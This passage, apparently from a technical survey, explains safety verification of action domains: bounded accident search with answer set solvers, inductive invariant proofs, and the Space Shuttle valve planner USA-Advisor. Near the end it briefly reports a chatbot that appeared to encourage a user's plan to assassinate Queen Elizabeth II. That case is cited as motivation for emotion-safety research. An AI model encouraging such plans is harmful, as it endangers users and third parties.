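The laws for stop, openGate and closeGate stay the same. The three fluents have eight combinations of values, and the static law excludes the one in which the gate is open, the arm is running and the interlock is intact. Of the seven remaining states, one is unsafe: the gate is open, the arm is running and the interlock is broken.

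The day begins with the gate closed, the arm stopped and the interlock intact. At each step, one of the five actions occurs or none does, so there are 36 sequences of two steps. None ends in the unsafe state, because all three fluents have to change and each action can bring only one of them to its dangerous value. With horizon 3 there are 216 sequences, and the solver returns four:

- start, breakInterlock, openGate
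- breakInterlock, start, openGate
- breakInterlock, openGate, start
- openGate, breakInterlock, start

The same three actions have two other orders, and in both of them the interlock does its job before it breaks. In "start, openGate, breakInterlock", opening the gate stops the arm, and the later failure does not restart it. In "openGate, start, breakInterlock", pressing start has no effect because the interlock is still cutting the power. (If the real controller stores the command and carries it out when power returns, this order is a fifth accident.)

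The second law for start is easy to forget. When the interlock could not break, "start causes Running if ¬Open" was enough, because the button never worked while the gate was open. Without the second law, the solver finds only the two accidents that end with openGate. A designer who saw only those two might add a lock that holds the gate shut while the arm runs, but the other two accidents would still be possible.

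With horizon 4, the solver returns 60 answer sets, but each is one of the same four accidents with an irrelevant step added, so it is best to increase the horizon one step at a time and stop at the first accident. Idle steps are still useful because they let a search with horizon 4 cover accidents that take only three steps. The basic encoding in *Answer Set Planning* requires exactly one action at every step, so each horizon has to be searched separately. In *Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models*, Heljanko and Niemelä allow idle steps only at the beginning, which keeps the shorter sequences and removes many of the duplicates.

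An accident sequence can also be used to test the real machine. Cosgun (2022), in *Dynamic Program State-Based Testing*, used answer set planning in this way on a car's adaptive cruise control and the game Pacman. When the system was not in the state a test required, the planner searched for actions that would bring it there.

### What an empty result leaves open

The search with horizon 2 finds nothing, although an accident is only one step further away. For this reason Heljanko and Niemelä consider bounded search to be at its best in "bug hunting" and harder to use for showing that a system is correct. An empty result becomes a proof only with a completeness threshold, which is a number of steps such that any reachable unsafe state can be reached within it. (Proofs by invariant do without a horizon altogether.)

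The number of states gives one such threshold. A shortest path to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice, because cutting out the steps between the two visits would make it shorter. With seven states, it therefore has at most six steps. But with twenty fluents the threshold can exceed a million steps, which is further ahead than any solver can search.

One can often stop much earlier by looking for the longest path without a repeated state. This takes a separate program, which leaves out the unsafe goal and requires the states at any two times to differ:

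    differ(S,T) :- open(S), -open(T).
    differ(S,T) :- -open(S), open(T).
    :- S = 0..n, T = S+1..n, not differ(S,T).

The other fluents need the same pair of rules for "differ". If this program has no answer set for k steps, every path of k steps or more repeats a state. Every reachable state can then be reached in fewer than k steps, so if a search with horizon k − 1 finds no path to an unsafe state, the system is safe.

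To check whether the cell is safe as long as the interlock works, we delete breakInterlock. The longest path that doesn't repeat a state is then start followed by openGate, which visits three states. The program has no answer set for three steps, so a search with horizon 2 that finds no path to an unsafe state now proves that none exists. The threshold based on the number of states would have required a horizon of 6.

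The method works badly when many things can change independently. With twenty independent switches, any combination can be reached in at most twenty steps. But flipping the switches one at a time in the right order visits all 1,048,576 combinations without repeating any, so the test for repetitions would take over a million steps to end.

### Properties of infinite runs

A designer may also want to check that whenever a gate is open, it eventually closes. Linear temporal logic can express this, because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Reasoning about Actions with Temporal Answer Sets* (Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré, 2011) combines an extension of this logic with answer set programming. In the resulting language, temporal formulas can serve as properties to check or as constraints on the system's behaviour, such as "the controller repeats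 this cycle forever".

A run in which the gate stays open forever is infinite, but a finite path can represent it if the last state matches an earlier one, because the system can then repeat the steps between them indefinitely. The 2011 method looks for such loops in longer and longer paths, so the search may never end if the property is true.

Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré (2015), in *Achieving completeness in the verification of action theories by Bounded Model Checking*, solved this problem. They use a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts an infinite run if the run passes through certain accepting states infinitely often. The procedure has four steps:

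1. Negate the property, so that a run satisfying the result is a counterexample.
2. Attach to each state of the system a record of what must still happen for the negation to be true.
3. Search for a path of distinct combined states that leads back to one of its own states, with an accepting state inside the loop. The accepting state guarantees that the run does not postpone something it owes forever.
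4. Increase the length until there is a counterexample, or until no path of that length has only distinct states.

The search always ends because there are finitely many combined states. It has to compare these rather than the system's states alone, because a counterexample may have to pass through the same system state twice with different things still to do.

Giordano and colleagues use the example of a mail robot that repeatedly checks two mailboxes and then delivers to employee a, delivers to employee b, or waits. The property to check is that whenever there is mail for a, the robot eventually delivers it. The search finds a counterexample in which new mail for b keeps arriving and the robot delivers to b every time. When they add rules that give priority to the employee who was not served last, the search ends after 15 steps without a counterexample, which proves the property.

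The proof requires comparing every pair of states, so the program grows with the square of the number of steps. When the robot had to serve several mailboxes in strict rotation, finding the longest path was feasible for up to six mailboxes. With six, it took 162 seconds. Giordano and colleagues conclude that this search is practical only if the domain leaves few choices.

Temporal constraints can also hide accidents. Adding "always ¬(Open ∧ Running)" as a constraint on the system's behaviour, instead of checking it as a property, removes every run that contains an accident. This is the same mistake as writing a requirement as a static law. The search can also miss accidents because every run in this logic is infinite. If an accident leaves the system in a deadlock, a state where no action is possible, the path to it can't continue and so doesn't count as a run. Adding a "wait" action that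 is always possible prevents this. Heljanko and Niemelä avoid the problem by also counting finite runs that end in a deadlock.

### What makes the search expensive

Heljanko and Niemelä describe systems as simple Petri nets, in which each place either holds a token or is empty. A place can be read as a fluent and a transition as an action. Searching for a deadlock within n steps is NP-complete if n itself, rather than its number of digits, counts toward the input size. Finding a path may be hard, but checking a proposed one is quick. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with a moderate amount of memory but may need exponential time. Reachability for descriptions in the action languages A and B is also PSPACE-complete.

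A binary counter shows how a system with a short description can have a very long path to a given state. If twenty fluents represent the counter's digits and the only action adds one, the shortest path from all zeros to all ones has 1,048,575 steps.

Unknown initial facts make planning harder because a plan has to work from every possible initial state, but a search for accidents only has to find one initial state from which an accident can happen.

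In practice, the solver's running time depends mainly on the size of the grounded program and on the horizon. An action with four parameters, each with ten possible values, grounds to 10,000 actions at every step. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Task Planning in Robotics*, measured the effect on a problem about couples who travel between hiking trails. Increasing the number of couples from five to ten raised clingo's average grounding time from 16 to 354 seconds, while solving time stayed below 0.8 seconds. Each additional fluent also enlarges the program because it needs its own inertia rules at every step.

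The horizon matters most when there is no path to an unsafe state. Dimopoulos, Gebser and colleagues (2018) present *plasp 3*, a planning system based on clingo, and describe a typical problem whose shortest plan has five steps. The searches with horizons 0 to 4 take 2, 2, 4, 9 and 16 units of time, and the successful search with horizon 5 takes 13. Most of the time goes into showing that no shorter plan exists. Trying several horizons at once reduces the total from 46 units to 40 or 38, because somewhat longer plans are easier to find. This helps to find accidents sooner, though not necessarily the shortest ones. It does not help with a safe system, where every horizon requires a slow search that finds no plan.

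Putting independent actions into the same step reduces the horizon. In the cell, breakInterlock and start have the same result in either order, so they can share a step, with openGate in the next. breakInterlock and openGate can also share a step, with start in the next. These two paths of two steps represent all four accidents. Heljanko and Niemelä tested this on a standard problem in which ten philosophers each pick up one fork and wait forever for another. Finding this deadlock took ten steps and 182.5 seconds with one action per step, but one step and less than 0.1 seconds with shared steps.

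The method combines actions only if they could also occur one after the other, so it still misses hazards that need two actions at exactly the same time, such as the simultaneous start and opening in the cell with a lock.

### Model checkers and classical planners

Dedicated model checkers can avoid the horizon. NuSMV, for instance, can compute all reachable states using binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that can represent a large set of states compactly. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Heljanko and Niemelä compared this method with their answer set search, using shared steps, on systems that contain a deadlock. Four of the results were:

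| System | Reachable states | Answer set search | NuSMV with decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEY(2) | 536 | nothing within 29 steps, after 2,090 s | 0.1 s |
| MMGT(4) | 66,308 | found at 8 steps, 174.9 s | 0.4 s |
| Q(1) | 123,596 | found at 9 steps, under 0.1 s | 2.9 s |
| DARTES(1) | over 1.5 million | found at 32 steps, 0.4 s | out of memory |

The times come from an early-2000s computer and obsolete solvers, but the pattern is still instructive. The answer set search failed on the smallest system, whose deadlock is more than 29 steps away, and took less than half a second on the largest, so the number of reachable states is a poor guide to how hard the search will be. Decision diagrams work well when the set of reachable states has a regular structure, but can otherwise run out of memory.

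Classical planners usually search forward through the states, guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal. Jiang and colleagues compared clingo with one of them, Fast Downward, on three kinds of task. Fast Downward was better at long plans. In block stacking, its running time hardly depended on the height of the tower, while clingo's grew with every additional step. Clingo was less sensitive to the number of objects, as long as the number of grounded actions did not grow too fast. It was also much faster at planning short routes through an office, where opening one door can make many rooms accessible from one another. These results favour clingo for finding accidents that take only a few events in a system with many connected parts, and a classical planner for finding those that take a long chain of events.

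Neither comparison measured how long it takes to show that a system is safe, because every task had a solution. In principle, a planner that searches exhaustively can prove safety by visiting every reachable state and finding none unsafe. Many planners do not accept static laws like the interlock law. None of the planners in the optimization track of the 2011 planning competition supported the derived facts that the office task requires, so Jiang and colleagues had to use a version of Fast Downward that does not guarantee the shortest plan. According to *Answer Set Planning*, only planners based on answer sets handle unrestricted static laws directly. With other planners, an engineer would have to rewrite the interlock law as effects of individual actions.

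## The Space Shuttle valve system: a full-size application

In the early 2000s, researchers applied these methods to a system far larger than the robot cell, the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which moved and turned the vehicle in orbit. It had 12 tanks, 44 jets, 66 valves, 33 switches and about 160 computer commands. Before a jet could fire, the crew had to open a leak-free path from the tanks to the jet for both fuel and oxidizer.

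Normally the astronauts looked up the right sequence of switches in a manual. A stuck switch or a leaking valve could make that sequence useless, and there were too many combinations of faults to plan for all of them in advance. Flight controllers then had to devise a new sequence and make sure it had no dangerous side effects. According to Yang, a single error could lead to anything from an aborted mission to the loss of the crew.

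Gelfond and Watson, in *On methodology of representing knowledge in dynamic domains*, described the system in an action language and designed a program to check proposed plans. Nogueira, Balduccini and colleagues (2001), in *An A-Prolog Decision Support System for the Space Shuttle*, presented a larger successor, USA-Advisor, which could find plans as well as check them. Its name refers to United Space Alliance, the company that managed Shuttle operations for NASA.

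### Pipes, switches and circuits

The plumbing module has about 40 rules and treats the pipes as a graph. The nodes are tanks, jets and junctions, and "link(M,N,V)" means that a pipe leads from node M to node N through valve V. Slightly simplified, the main rules that Balduccini and colleagues give for pressure and leaks are

    pressurized(N,K,T) :- link(M,N,V), open(V,T), pressurized(M,K,T), not leaking(N,T).
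    leaking(N,T) :- link(N,M,V), open(V,T), hasLeak(V).
    leaking(N,T) :- link(N,M,V), open(V,T), leaking(M,T).

A node that isn't leaking gets pressure from tank K if an open valve connects it to a node that already has pressure from K. A node is leaking if an open valve on a pipe leading out of it has a leak or leads to a leaking node.

Suppose a tank feeds a junction, and the junction feeds two jets. The first jet is ready to fire, and the valve to the second jet has a leak but is closed. If an astronaut opens the leaking valve, the junction starts to leak and loses pressure, so the first jet is no longer ready, even though nobody has touched its valve. The three rules linking these steps are static laws, so the model predicts the outcome without any statement about the effects of that switch.

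The rules for pressure are circular because a pipe called the crossfeed connects the left and right sides of the system, and propellant can flow through it in either direction. Despite this circularity, two junctions in an answer set cannot keep each other under pressure without a tank. Balduccini and Gelfond, in *Model-Based Reasoning for Complex Flight Systems*, note that these loops rule out the known shortcut of turning the rules into a propositional formula for a SAT solver.

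Each switch controls a fuel valve and an oxidizer valve, and has three positions: "open", "closed" and "gpc". The last stands for "general purpose computer" and leaves the valves to computer commands. The valve control module contains rules such as

    position(S,P,T+1) :- occurs(flip(S,P),T), not stuck(S).
    position(V,P,T) :- controls(S,V), position(S,P,T), P != gpc,
                       not stuck(V), not badCircuit(V).

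The dynamic law moves the switch, and the static law moves the switch's valves in the same step. The user enters a stuck valve as a fact, which sets the valve's initial position and stops the static law from applying to it. Inertia then keeps the valve where it is.

Because the rules use default negation, a switch counts as working unless someone has reported it stuck. That keeps the list of facts short, but a plan may depend on a switch whose fault nobody has noticed. (A separate module can work backward from unexpected observations to possible faults.)

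All modules share the same inertia rule, where F is any fluent or its negation:

    holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not -holds(F,T+1), not nonInertial(F).

The last condition exempts fluents such as "leaking". Without it, a junction would go on leaking after someone had closed the faulty valve.

A third module describes the electrical circuits between the switches and the valves, with signals that can be 0, 1 or unknown. It contains about 50 rules and grew out of a separate project on digital circuits. The program includes only faulty circuits, because the simpler rules above give the valve's position when a circuit has no fault. A Java interface selects the modules, which keeps the grounded program small.

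The simpler rules also cannot predict what happens when a switch is set to open and the computer commands the valve to close. The model marks this input as abnormal and uses the circuit description to determine the valve's position, so conflicting commands remain possible in the model.

### The planner and its shortcuts

To check a plan, USA-Advisor adds it to the program and tests whether the result has an answer set in which the jets are ready. To find a plan, it lets the solver choose the actions:

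    {occurs(A,T) : actionOf(A,R)} 1 :- subsystem(R), T < n, not ready(R,T).

The forward, left and right subsystems can each perform one action per step until they are ready for the maneuver. Treating them as three parallel planning problems shortens the plans. In some cases, this cut the time to find a five-step plan from a few hours to a few seconds.

The drawback of this rule is that the planner misses a few rare plans. Suppose a maneuver needs only jets on the right, but the tanks on the right are unusable. The left subsystem has nothing to prepare, so it counts as ready from the start and the planner never operates its valves, even if the right side needs propellant from the left through the crossfeed. *USA-Smart*, Balduccini's paper on the system's successor, changes the rule so that a subsystem stays active while another subsystem connected to it by the crossfeed is not ready.

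The definition of the goal has a related gap. Balduccini and colleagues require each subsystem to be ready at some step, but not all three at the same step. This makes no difference if the subsystems are independent, but if the crossfeed is open, a later leak on one side can take away the pressure on the other. Yang's later version closes the gap by testing all three at the last step.

With more than 200 actions, the planner also needed heuristics, which make up 15 of its roughly 20 rules. One forbids repeating an action. Another forbids opening a working valve if the node before it has no pressure:

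    :- link(M,N,V), open(V,T), not pressurized(M,T), not hasLeak(V), not stuck(V).

On problems with many faults, the most effective heuristics reduced the search from hours to seconds, according to Balduccini and Gelfond.

A search for accidents would have to omit these constraints, because a real astronaut can flip a switch twice or open a valve too early. The heuristics are in a separate module, so one can remove them and keep the description of the hardware.

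### Two thousand combinations of faults

Balduccini and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with a maneuver and a set of faults. There were ten groups of 200, which differed in the number of mechanical and electrical faults:

| Mechanical faults | Electrical faults | Average time (seconds) | Problems without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.6 | 28 |
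| 8 | 0 | 11.5 | 63 |
| 10 | 0 | 22.4 | 96 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.1 | 60 |
| 5 | 3 | 13.8 | 102 |
| 8 | 5 | 8.4 | 138 |
| 10 | 3 | 20.2 | 177 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.2 | 162 |
| 10 | 7 | 11.0 | 143 |

The planner took about 11 seconds per problem on average. NASA wanted a plan within 20 minutes, and the planner exceeded that limit in only 2 cases. The tests ran on a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 with 1.5 GB of memory and the solver Smodels, so the times are only of historical interest.

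The planner found no plan of up to ten steps in 976 of the 2,000 problems. It tried maximum lengths from 3 to 10 in turn and gave up on a length after 600 seconds, so some of these cases may include unfinished searches. But all 2,000 problems together took about 22,200 seconds, so at most 36 searches can have been interrupted. For at least 940 of the 976 cases, the solver therefore established that no plan of up to ten steps satisfies its rules. A longer plan may still exist, or one that the planner misses because it treats the subsystems as independent.

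The experiment shows that a solver could reason about a real machine of this size quickly enough to be useful in an emergency. It does not show that the plans were safe. None of the runs searched for a dangerous state, and the goal was only that the jets be ready, so a side effect mattered only if it interfered with that. The same model could support a search for hazards, however. Leaks spread backward through open valves in the model, so one extra rule is enough to detect when a tank is losing propellant:

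    unsafe(T) :- tank(N), leaking(N,T).

One could then check every step of a proposed plan for this condition, or search for the shortest sequence of switch flips that causes it.

Balduccini and Gelfond call the system's plans "provably correct", but they explain that the proof shows only that the program follows from the causal laws. Only experts on the Shuttle can confirm the laws themselves.

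### Requirements that can give way

Many of the plans were correct but not what a flight controller would choose. Controllers avoided the crossfeed because it could leave the two sides with unequal amounts of propellant. They also avoided computer commands, which normally required them to prepare a software patch and send it to the Shuttle. But sometimes there was no other way, so it would have been wrong to prohibit these options entirely.

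Balduccini and colleagues expressed such soft requirements with consistency-restoring rules, which a solver may use only when the program would otherwise have no answer set. For the crossfeed, they combine one such rule, written with "+-", with an ordinary constraint:

    allowed(crossfeed,R,T) +- subsystem(R).
    :- occurs(A,T), actionOf(A,R), opensCrossfeed(A), not allowed(crossfeed,R,T).

The constraint forbids opening the crossfeed without permission. The solver first ignores the consistency-restoring rule, so it has no permission and every plan must avoid the crossfeed. If no answer set exists, it looks for a minimal set of permissions that produces one, meaning that no proper subset would be enough.

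On the same 2,000 problems, this reduced uses of the crossfeed and computer commands from 3,089 to 119. A similar rule against unnecessary actions helped reduce the total number of actions from 8,102 to 6,507. But the average time rose to 238 seconds, and 43 problems took longer than 20 minutes.

"If possible" applies only among plans of the same length. The planner tries shorter plans first, so it will open the crossfeed in a four-step plan even if a five-step plan could avoid it.

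One can also rank the permissions. The jets could draw on the propellant of the Shuttle's main orbital engines, but the crew needed that propellant for a safe return to Earth, so controllers preferred the crossfeed. They also preferred computer commands to having the crew repair switches, which was slow and could cause short circuits. Balduccini describes a case where these preferences conflict because the only options are to use the engines' propellant with computer commands or to use the crossfeed after repairing the switches. Each preference rules out one option, so the planner returns no plan. Balduccini defends this result on the grounds that a human controller would also want to discuss such a choice with colleagues. The user still needs to know whether the preferences conflict or no plan could work at all, and Balduccini mentions that further rules can report which is the case.

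Soft requirements are suitable for avoiding waste or inconvenience, but not for conditions that must never be violated. If "never open the gate while the arm is running" were a soft requirement, a planner with no other way to reach its goal would open the gate.

### The version in BC and later systems

In 2014, Yang rewrote the plumbing and valve control modules in the language BC, assuming that all circuits work. The result is shorter than the original program. For example, one declaration that a device's position is an inertial fluent with several possible values replaces three rules. Yang also reports that newer solvers could find the same plans quickly without the heuristics.

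The automatic translation from BC was more convenient than the handwritten program but slower. On one problem, the translation took 28 seconds to ground and 5 seconds to solve, while the handwritten program took less than a tenth of a second for both. The translation's grounded program was also about 800 times as large.

On two smaller problems, one with around 5,000 plans and the other with close to 100,000, both versions produced the same set of plans. This is good evidence that the translation is faithful, but both versions could share a mistake about the hardware, and two problems leave most of the rules untested. Yang's printed program appears to contain such a mistake. Its rule for when the right subsystem is ready for a positive yaw (a turn to one side) tests whether a jet on the left is ready. Under that rule, the right subsystem could count as ready with none of its own jets working,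 and comparing plans for other maneuvers would not reveal this.

In the 2005 dissertation *Building knowledge systems in A-Prolog*, Nogueira reports that United Space Alliance had USA-Advisor in its possession. Balduccini and colleagues add that the company's programmers were extending it to other systems of the Shuttle and the International Space Station, but do not describe any use during a flight.

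Yang also used BC to plan for robots in a university building. In one example, a robot that has to collect mail compares what it senses after each action with what the plan predicts. If it tries to approach a door and finds that it is not facing the door, it makes a new plan from its actual position. USA-Advisor had no such feedback and relied on people to enter the faults. Yang gives no timings for the robots.

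*Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) reports more recent measurements for a solver that reroutes flights and reconfigures airspace sectors to reduce overload. In one series of experiments, grounding took 11 or 12 seconds, but every run lasted about 30 minutes, and the resulting plans still left some overload. These times are not comparable with the Shuttle's 11 seconds, because the air traffic program looks for the best plan it can find, whereas USA-Advisor stopped at the first plan that worked.

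## Proving that no unsafe state is reachable

A proof of safety has to cover histories of every length. A bounded search, such as USA-Advisor's search for plans of up to ten steps, leaves longer histories unchecked. Regression handles only one given sequence of actions at a time, so the proof also needs mathematical induction.

### Induction over situations

*Proving Properties of States in the Situation Calculus* (Reiter, 1993) set out the method. It relies on the foundational axiom that if S₀ has a property, and every action preserves that property, then every situation has it. Without this axiom, the theory would allow situations that no finite sequence of actions reaches from S₀, and it could not rule out an accident in one of them.

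To show that a condition φ is true in every executable situation, one proves two things:

    φ(S₀)
    for every a and s: φ(s) ∧ Poss(a, s) → φ(do(a, s))

The second line, the induction step, covers only one action, so regression through that action turns it into a statement about s alone, which requires only ordinary first-order reasoning.

For the cell, φ is the condition that the gate is not open while the arm is running. It is true in S₀, where the gate is closed and the arm stopped. With the lock on the gate and the controller's rule about starting, the four cases of the induction step are:

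| Action | When it is possible | What must be true before it for φ to be true after it |
|---|---|---|
| openGate | the arm is not running | the arm is not running |
| start | the gate is not open | the gate is not open |
| closeGate | always | nothing |
| stop | always | nothing |

In each row, the second column implies the third, so no executable sequence of actions, however long, leads to the unsafe state. The proof doesn't use the assumption that the cell was safe before the action. It would need that assumption for an action that changes neither fluent, such as turning on a light, because regression then returns φ itself.

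If the controller could start the arm at any time, the second row would fail. The cell could be in a safe state, with the gate open and the arm stopped, and starting the arm would then cause an accident. A visitor can open the gate while the arm is stopped, so the failure would reflect a real hazard.

The method also works when the number of objects is not known in advance. In *Automating Proofs of Integrity Constraints in Situation Calculus*, Bertossi, Pinto and colleagues apply it to a library database in which no two books with different ISBNs may share an identification number. A librarian can add a book only if its number is not in use. Suppose that after an addition, two entries share a number. If both entries are the new one, they have the same ISBN. If both are old, they have the same ISBN by the induction hypothesis. If one is new and the other old, the number was already in use,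 so the librarian could not have added the book. Deleting a book cannot create a conflict, so the constraint holds however many books the library acquires.

Bertossi and colleagues used an induction theorem prover to find this proof automatically. The prover could not handle quantifiers, so they replaced "no book has this number" with a function that goes through the finite list of objects mentioned so far. They note that ordinary database systems test a constraint at each transaction but do not prove that it can never be violated.

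### A true condition that induction cannot prove

Now suppose that the gate's lock responds to a warning lamp instead of the arm. A visitor can open the gate only when the lamp is off. The controller can start the arm only when the gate is closed. Starting turns on both the arm and the lamp, and stopping turns off both:

    Poss(openGate, s) ↔ ¬Lamp(s)
    Poss(start, s) ↔ ¬Open(s)
    Running(do(a, s)) ↔ a = start ∨ (Running(s) ∧ a ≠ stop)
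    Lamp(do(a, s)) ↔ a = start ∨ (Lamp(s) ∧ a ≠ stop)

The axiom for Open and the preconditions of the other two actions stay the same, and the lamp is off at first. This cell is safe too, because the lamp is on whenever the arm is running. Yet the induction step fails for openGate, because it requires that if the cell is safe and the lamp is off, then the arm is not running. That is false in a state where the gate is closed, the arm is running and the lamp is off.

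The cell can never reach that state, but the induction hypothesis does not exclude it, because the hypothesis is only that the gate is not open while the arm is running. This condition is an invariant (it is true in every reachable state), but it is not inductive.

The remedy is to prove more. Let the new condition be

    ¬(Open ∧ Running) ∧ (Running → Lamp)

Both parts are true at the start. A visitor can open the gate only when the lamp is off. The second part then implies that the arm is not running, so the first part stays true. The second part also stays true after every action, because start makes Running and Lamp true together, stop makes them false together, and the gate affects neither. The stronger condition is therefore inductive, and it implies the original one.

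A solver can do the same check on an answer set program. One sets the horizon to 1, replaces the initial facts with awareness axioms so that every fluent can begin true or false, and adds

    :- open(0), running(0).
    :- not unsafe(1).

Each answer set is then a single step from a safe state to an unsafe one. The lamp cell has exactly one, in which someone opens the gate while the arm is running and the lamp is off. After adding "if running, the lamp is on" to the assumptions at time 0, one also has to check that no step violates this new condition.

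This version of the proof is about states rather than histories, which is enough because every reachable state lies at the end of a finite path. *Inductive properties of states* similarly shows, within the situation calculus, that induction does not need the tree of situations if the system is deterministic. The version with a solver also covers static laws and, if the choice rule permits them, simultaneous actions. It would find that the lamp cell is unsafe if a visitor can open the gate in the same step as the arm starts. The proof in the situation calculus misses this because it allows only one action at a time.

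Unlike a bounded search, an inductive proof needs no completeness threshold. Even if a system's longest path has a million steps, the proof only has to check single steps. The main difficulty is finding the right condition to check.

### Computing the missing condition

Kelly and Pearce, in *Property Persistence in the Situation Calculus*, gave a procedure that can find it. Kelly (2008), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*, develops the procedure in more detail. The persistence condition of φ is a formula that is true in exactly those situations where φ is true and will stay true whatever possible actions follow. One approximates it step by step:

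    P⁰ = φ
    Pⁿ⁺¹ = Pⁿ ∧ (after every possible action, Pⁿ is true)

Regression turns the part in brackets into a condition on the present situation. Pⁿ is true in exactly those situations where φ stays true throughout every sequence of up to n possible actions. If Pⁿ implies Pⁿ⁺¹, checking longer sequences adds nothing, and Kelly proves that Pⁿ is then the persistence condition. Such a formula is called a fixpoint because repeating the step leaves it unchanged.

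In the lamp cell, P⁰ is ¬(Open ∧ Running). Three of the four actions add nothing to it. The fourth, openGate, adds the condition that if the lamp is off, the arm is not running, or equivalently that if the arm is running, the lamp is on. So P¹ is the stronger condition from the proof above, and the procedure produces it in one step without requiring any insight into the lamp's purpose. Every action preserves P¹, so P¹ implies P² and the procedure stops. P¹ is true in S₀, which completes the proof of safety.

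The three fluents have eight combinations of values. Six satisfy the original condition and five satisfy P¹, but the cell can reach only three of those five. The other two have the lamp on and the arm stopped, and no accident could follow from them either. An inductive invariant may include unreachable states as long as no action leads from any of them to a violation.

The procedure also finds accidents. Suppose that maintenance staff can switch off the lamp by hand at any time. P¹ is the same as before, but switching off the lamp while the arm is running can now make it false. P² therefore requires that the arm not be running. P³ also requires that the gate be open, since otherwise the controller could start the arm. The gate is closed in S₀, so P³ is false there, and an accident can happen within three steps: start the arm, switch off the lamp, open the gate.

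One can also restrict which future actions are considered. Leaving out the manual lamp switch gives P¹ again, so the cell is safe as long as nobody touches that switch. This finding is more useful than just "unsafe". Kelly uses the same restriction to check whether an agent can reach a goal through its own actions or needs help from others. The formula does not depend on the initial situation, so one can compute it once and evaluate it in many situations.

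The procedure does not always stop. Kelly's example works like an endless row of dominoes in which a domino can fall only if its right-hand neighbour has fallen. For the first domino to stay standing for one step, the second must be standing; for two steps, the third must be standing as well, and so on. The full condition is that every domino to the right is standing, but the procedure never reaches it because each round adds only one domino. With finitely many actions and objects, the procedure must stop, because there are only finitely many different conditions to try.

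### Discovering invariants automatically

Li, Fan and Liu, in *Reasoning about State Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, automated the search for inductive conditions and tested it on standard planning problems. (They call an invariant a "state constraint", and use "state invariant" for a condition that every possible action preserves.)

Their program starts with a condition φ about all objects, such as "no block is both in the robot's hand and on the table". For each action, it regresses the claim that φ is true afterward and splits the result into clauses, each of which lists alternatives joined by "or". If φ and the invariants proved so far imply every clause, the actions preserve φ. Otherwise, the program strengthens φ by adding a clause that they do not imply, and tries again. If φ is an invariant, so is every such clause, because a reachable state that violated the clause would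 be one action away from a state that violates φ.

In the lamp cell, the only new clause would be "the lamp is on or the arm is not running". The program also tries parts of a clause, since shorter conditions are easier to understand and check. Neither part would work here, because "the lamp is on" is false at the start and "the arm is not running" becomes false when the controller starts the arm.

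For the condition about the block in the robot's hand, the program had to add three others:

- A block that is on another block is not on the table.
- A block that is on another block is not in the hand.
- A block is on at most one other block.

The four conditions together are inductive, so the program proved four invariants when given only one to check. It can also search for invariants without being given one, by trying every condition with one or two parts and using each invariant it proves to help prove the next.

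Li and colleagues ran these tests on an old dual-core computer in three domains: stacking blocks, transporting packages by truck and airplane, and scheduling satellite observations.

| Domain | Trying all short conditions | Fastest single proof | Slowest single proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 15 minutes | 1.8 s | 1,402.8 s |
| Transport | 17 minutes | 19.2 s | 68.8 s |
| Satellites | 10 minutes | 2.5 s | 14.8 s |

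The slowest proof was of the seemingly obvious fact that two blocks are never each on top of the other. The program failed to prove it when conditions could have a length of at most 9, but succeeded when the limit was 14, because the proof depends on several other invariants. In the satellite domain, the program proved that at most one instrument on a satellite is switched on at a time. It also found that a satellite with an instrument switched on has no power available for another, so the fluent for available power serves the same purpose as the lamp.

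Lin had earlier found invariants in the blocks and transport domains by exhaustively searching small cases, and the program verified all of them. Its induction steps are valid for any number of blocks. The base case is much narrower, because Li and colleagues represented the possible initial situations by three arrangements of three blocks each. Anyone using the method to prove safety would have to ensure that the list of initial states is complete.

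Actions are also restricted to changing objects that they name, which excludes moving a briefcase together with its contents. If a condition says that something exists, as in "every block is in the hand, clear or under another block", the program can check whether it is already inductive but cannot strengthen it. The program may also never find the strengthening that some invariants need, so it can return "undetermined" as well as "true" or "false". Bradley and Manna had developed a related method for large circuits. It always reaches an answer because a circuit has finitely many states.

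### Imposing an invariant instead of proving it

An author can also write an invariant into the description. Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, do this in an action language for software that influences people's emotions, such as assistants for therapy or depression support. As a warning, they cite a person sentenced to nine years for attempting to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot appeared to encourage the plan.

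Their language describes an emotion by four fluents, following a psychological theory by Roseman:

- how well the situation fits the person's needs (low, undecided or high)
- how attainable the person's goals seem (low, undecided or high)
- who or what is responsible for the situation (self, other, environment or undecided)
- how much control the person seems to have (low, undecided or high)

This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 states, sixteen of which have names such as fear, hope or guilt. The new kind of statement is

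    G forbids to cause F

It means that if G is true at one time, F must not be true at the next, whatever action or indirect effect would bring it about. In the answer set program, it becomes a constraint over two consecutive times. One set of these rules aims to increase positive emotions and reduce negative ones. It includes the principle that goals must not come to seem less attainable, which in simplified form becomes

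    :- goal(low,T+1), goal(V,T), V != low.

If the person's goals do not seem out of reach at the start, then by induction they never will in any sequence the program allows. Another set of rules permits unpleasant emotions that may help the person in the long run. Brännström and Nieves compare the sequences the two sets allow.

Such an invariant is easy to prove because the constraint removes every step that would violate it. The constraint is useful for choosing the assistant's actions, since the assistant will not plan a message that the model predicts will be discouraging. But like a requirement written as a static law, it also removes events that can really happen, such as the person losing heart after a bad day at work. A search for harm therefore has to leave out such constraints and look for a sequence of steps that would violate them.

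### When the number of objects has no limit

It is easy to build an automatic check that always gives an answer if there are finitely many states. The warehouse of De Giacomo and colleagues has infinitely many states because its supply of items is unlimited. They prove that verification is still decidable if the theory is bounded, meaning that for some fixed number b, each fluent is true of fewer than b objects (or pairs or longer combinations of objects) in every executable situation.

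The warehouse is bounded because its k storage locations and its dock each hold at most one item, even though a long history may involve millions of different items.

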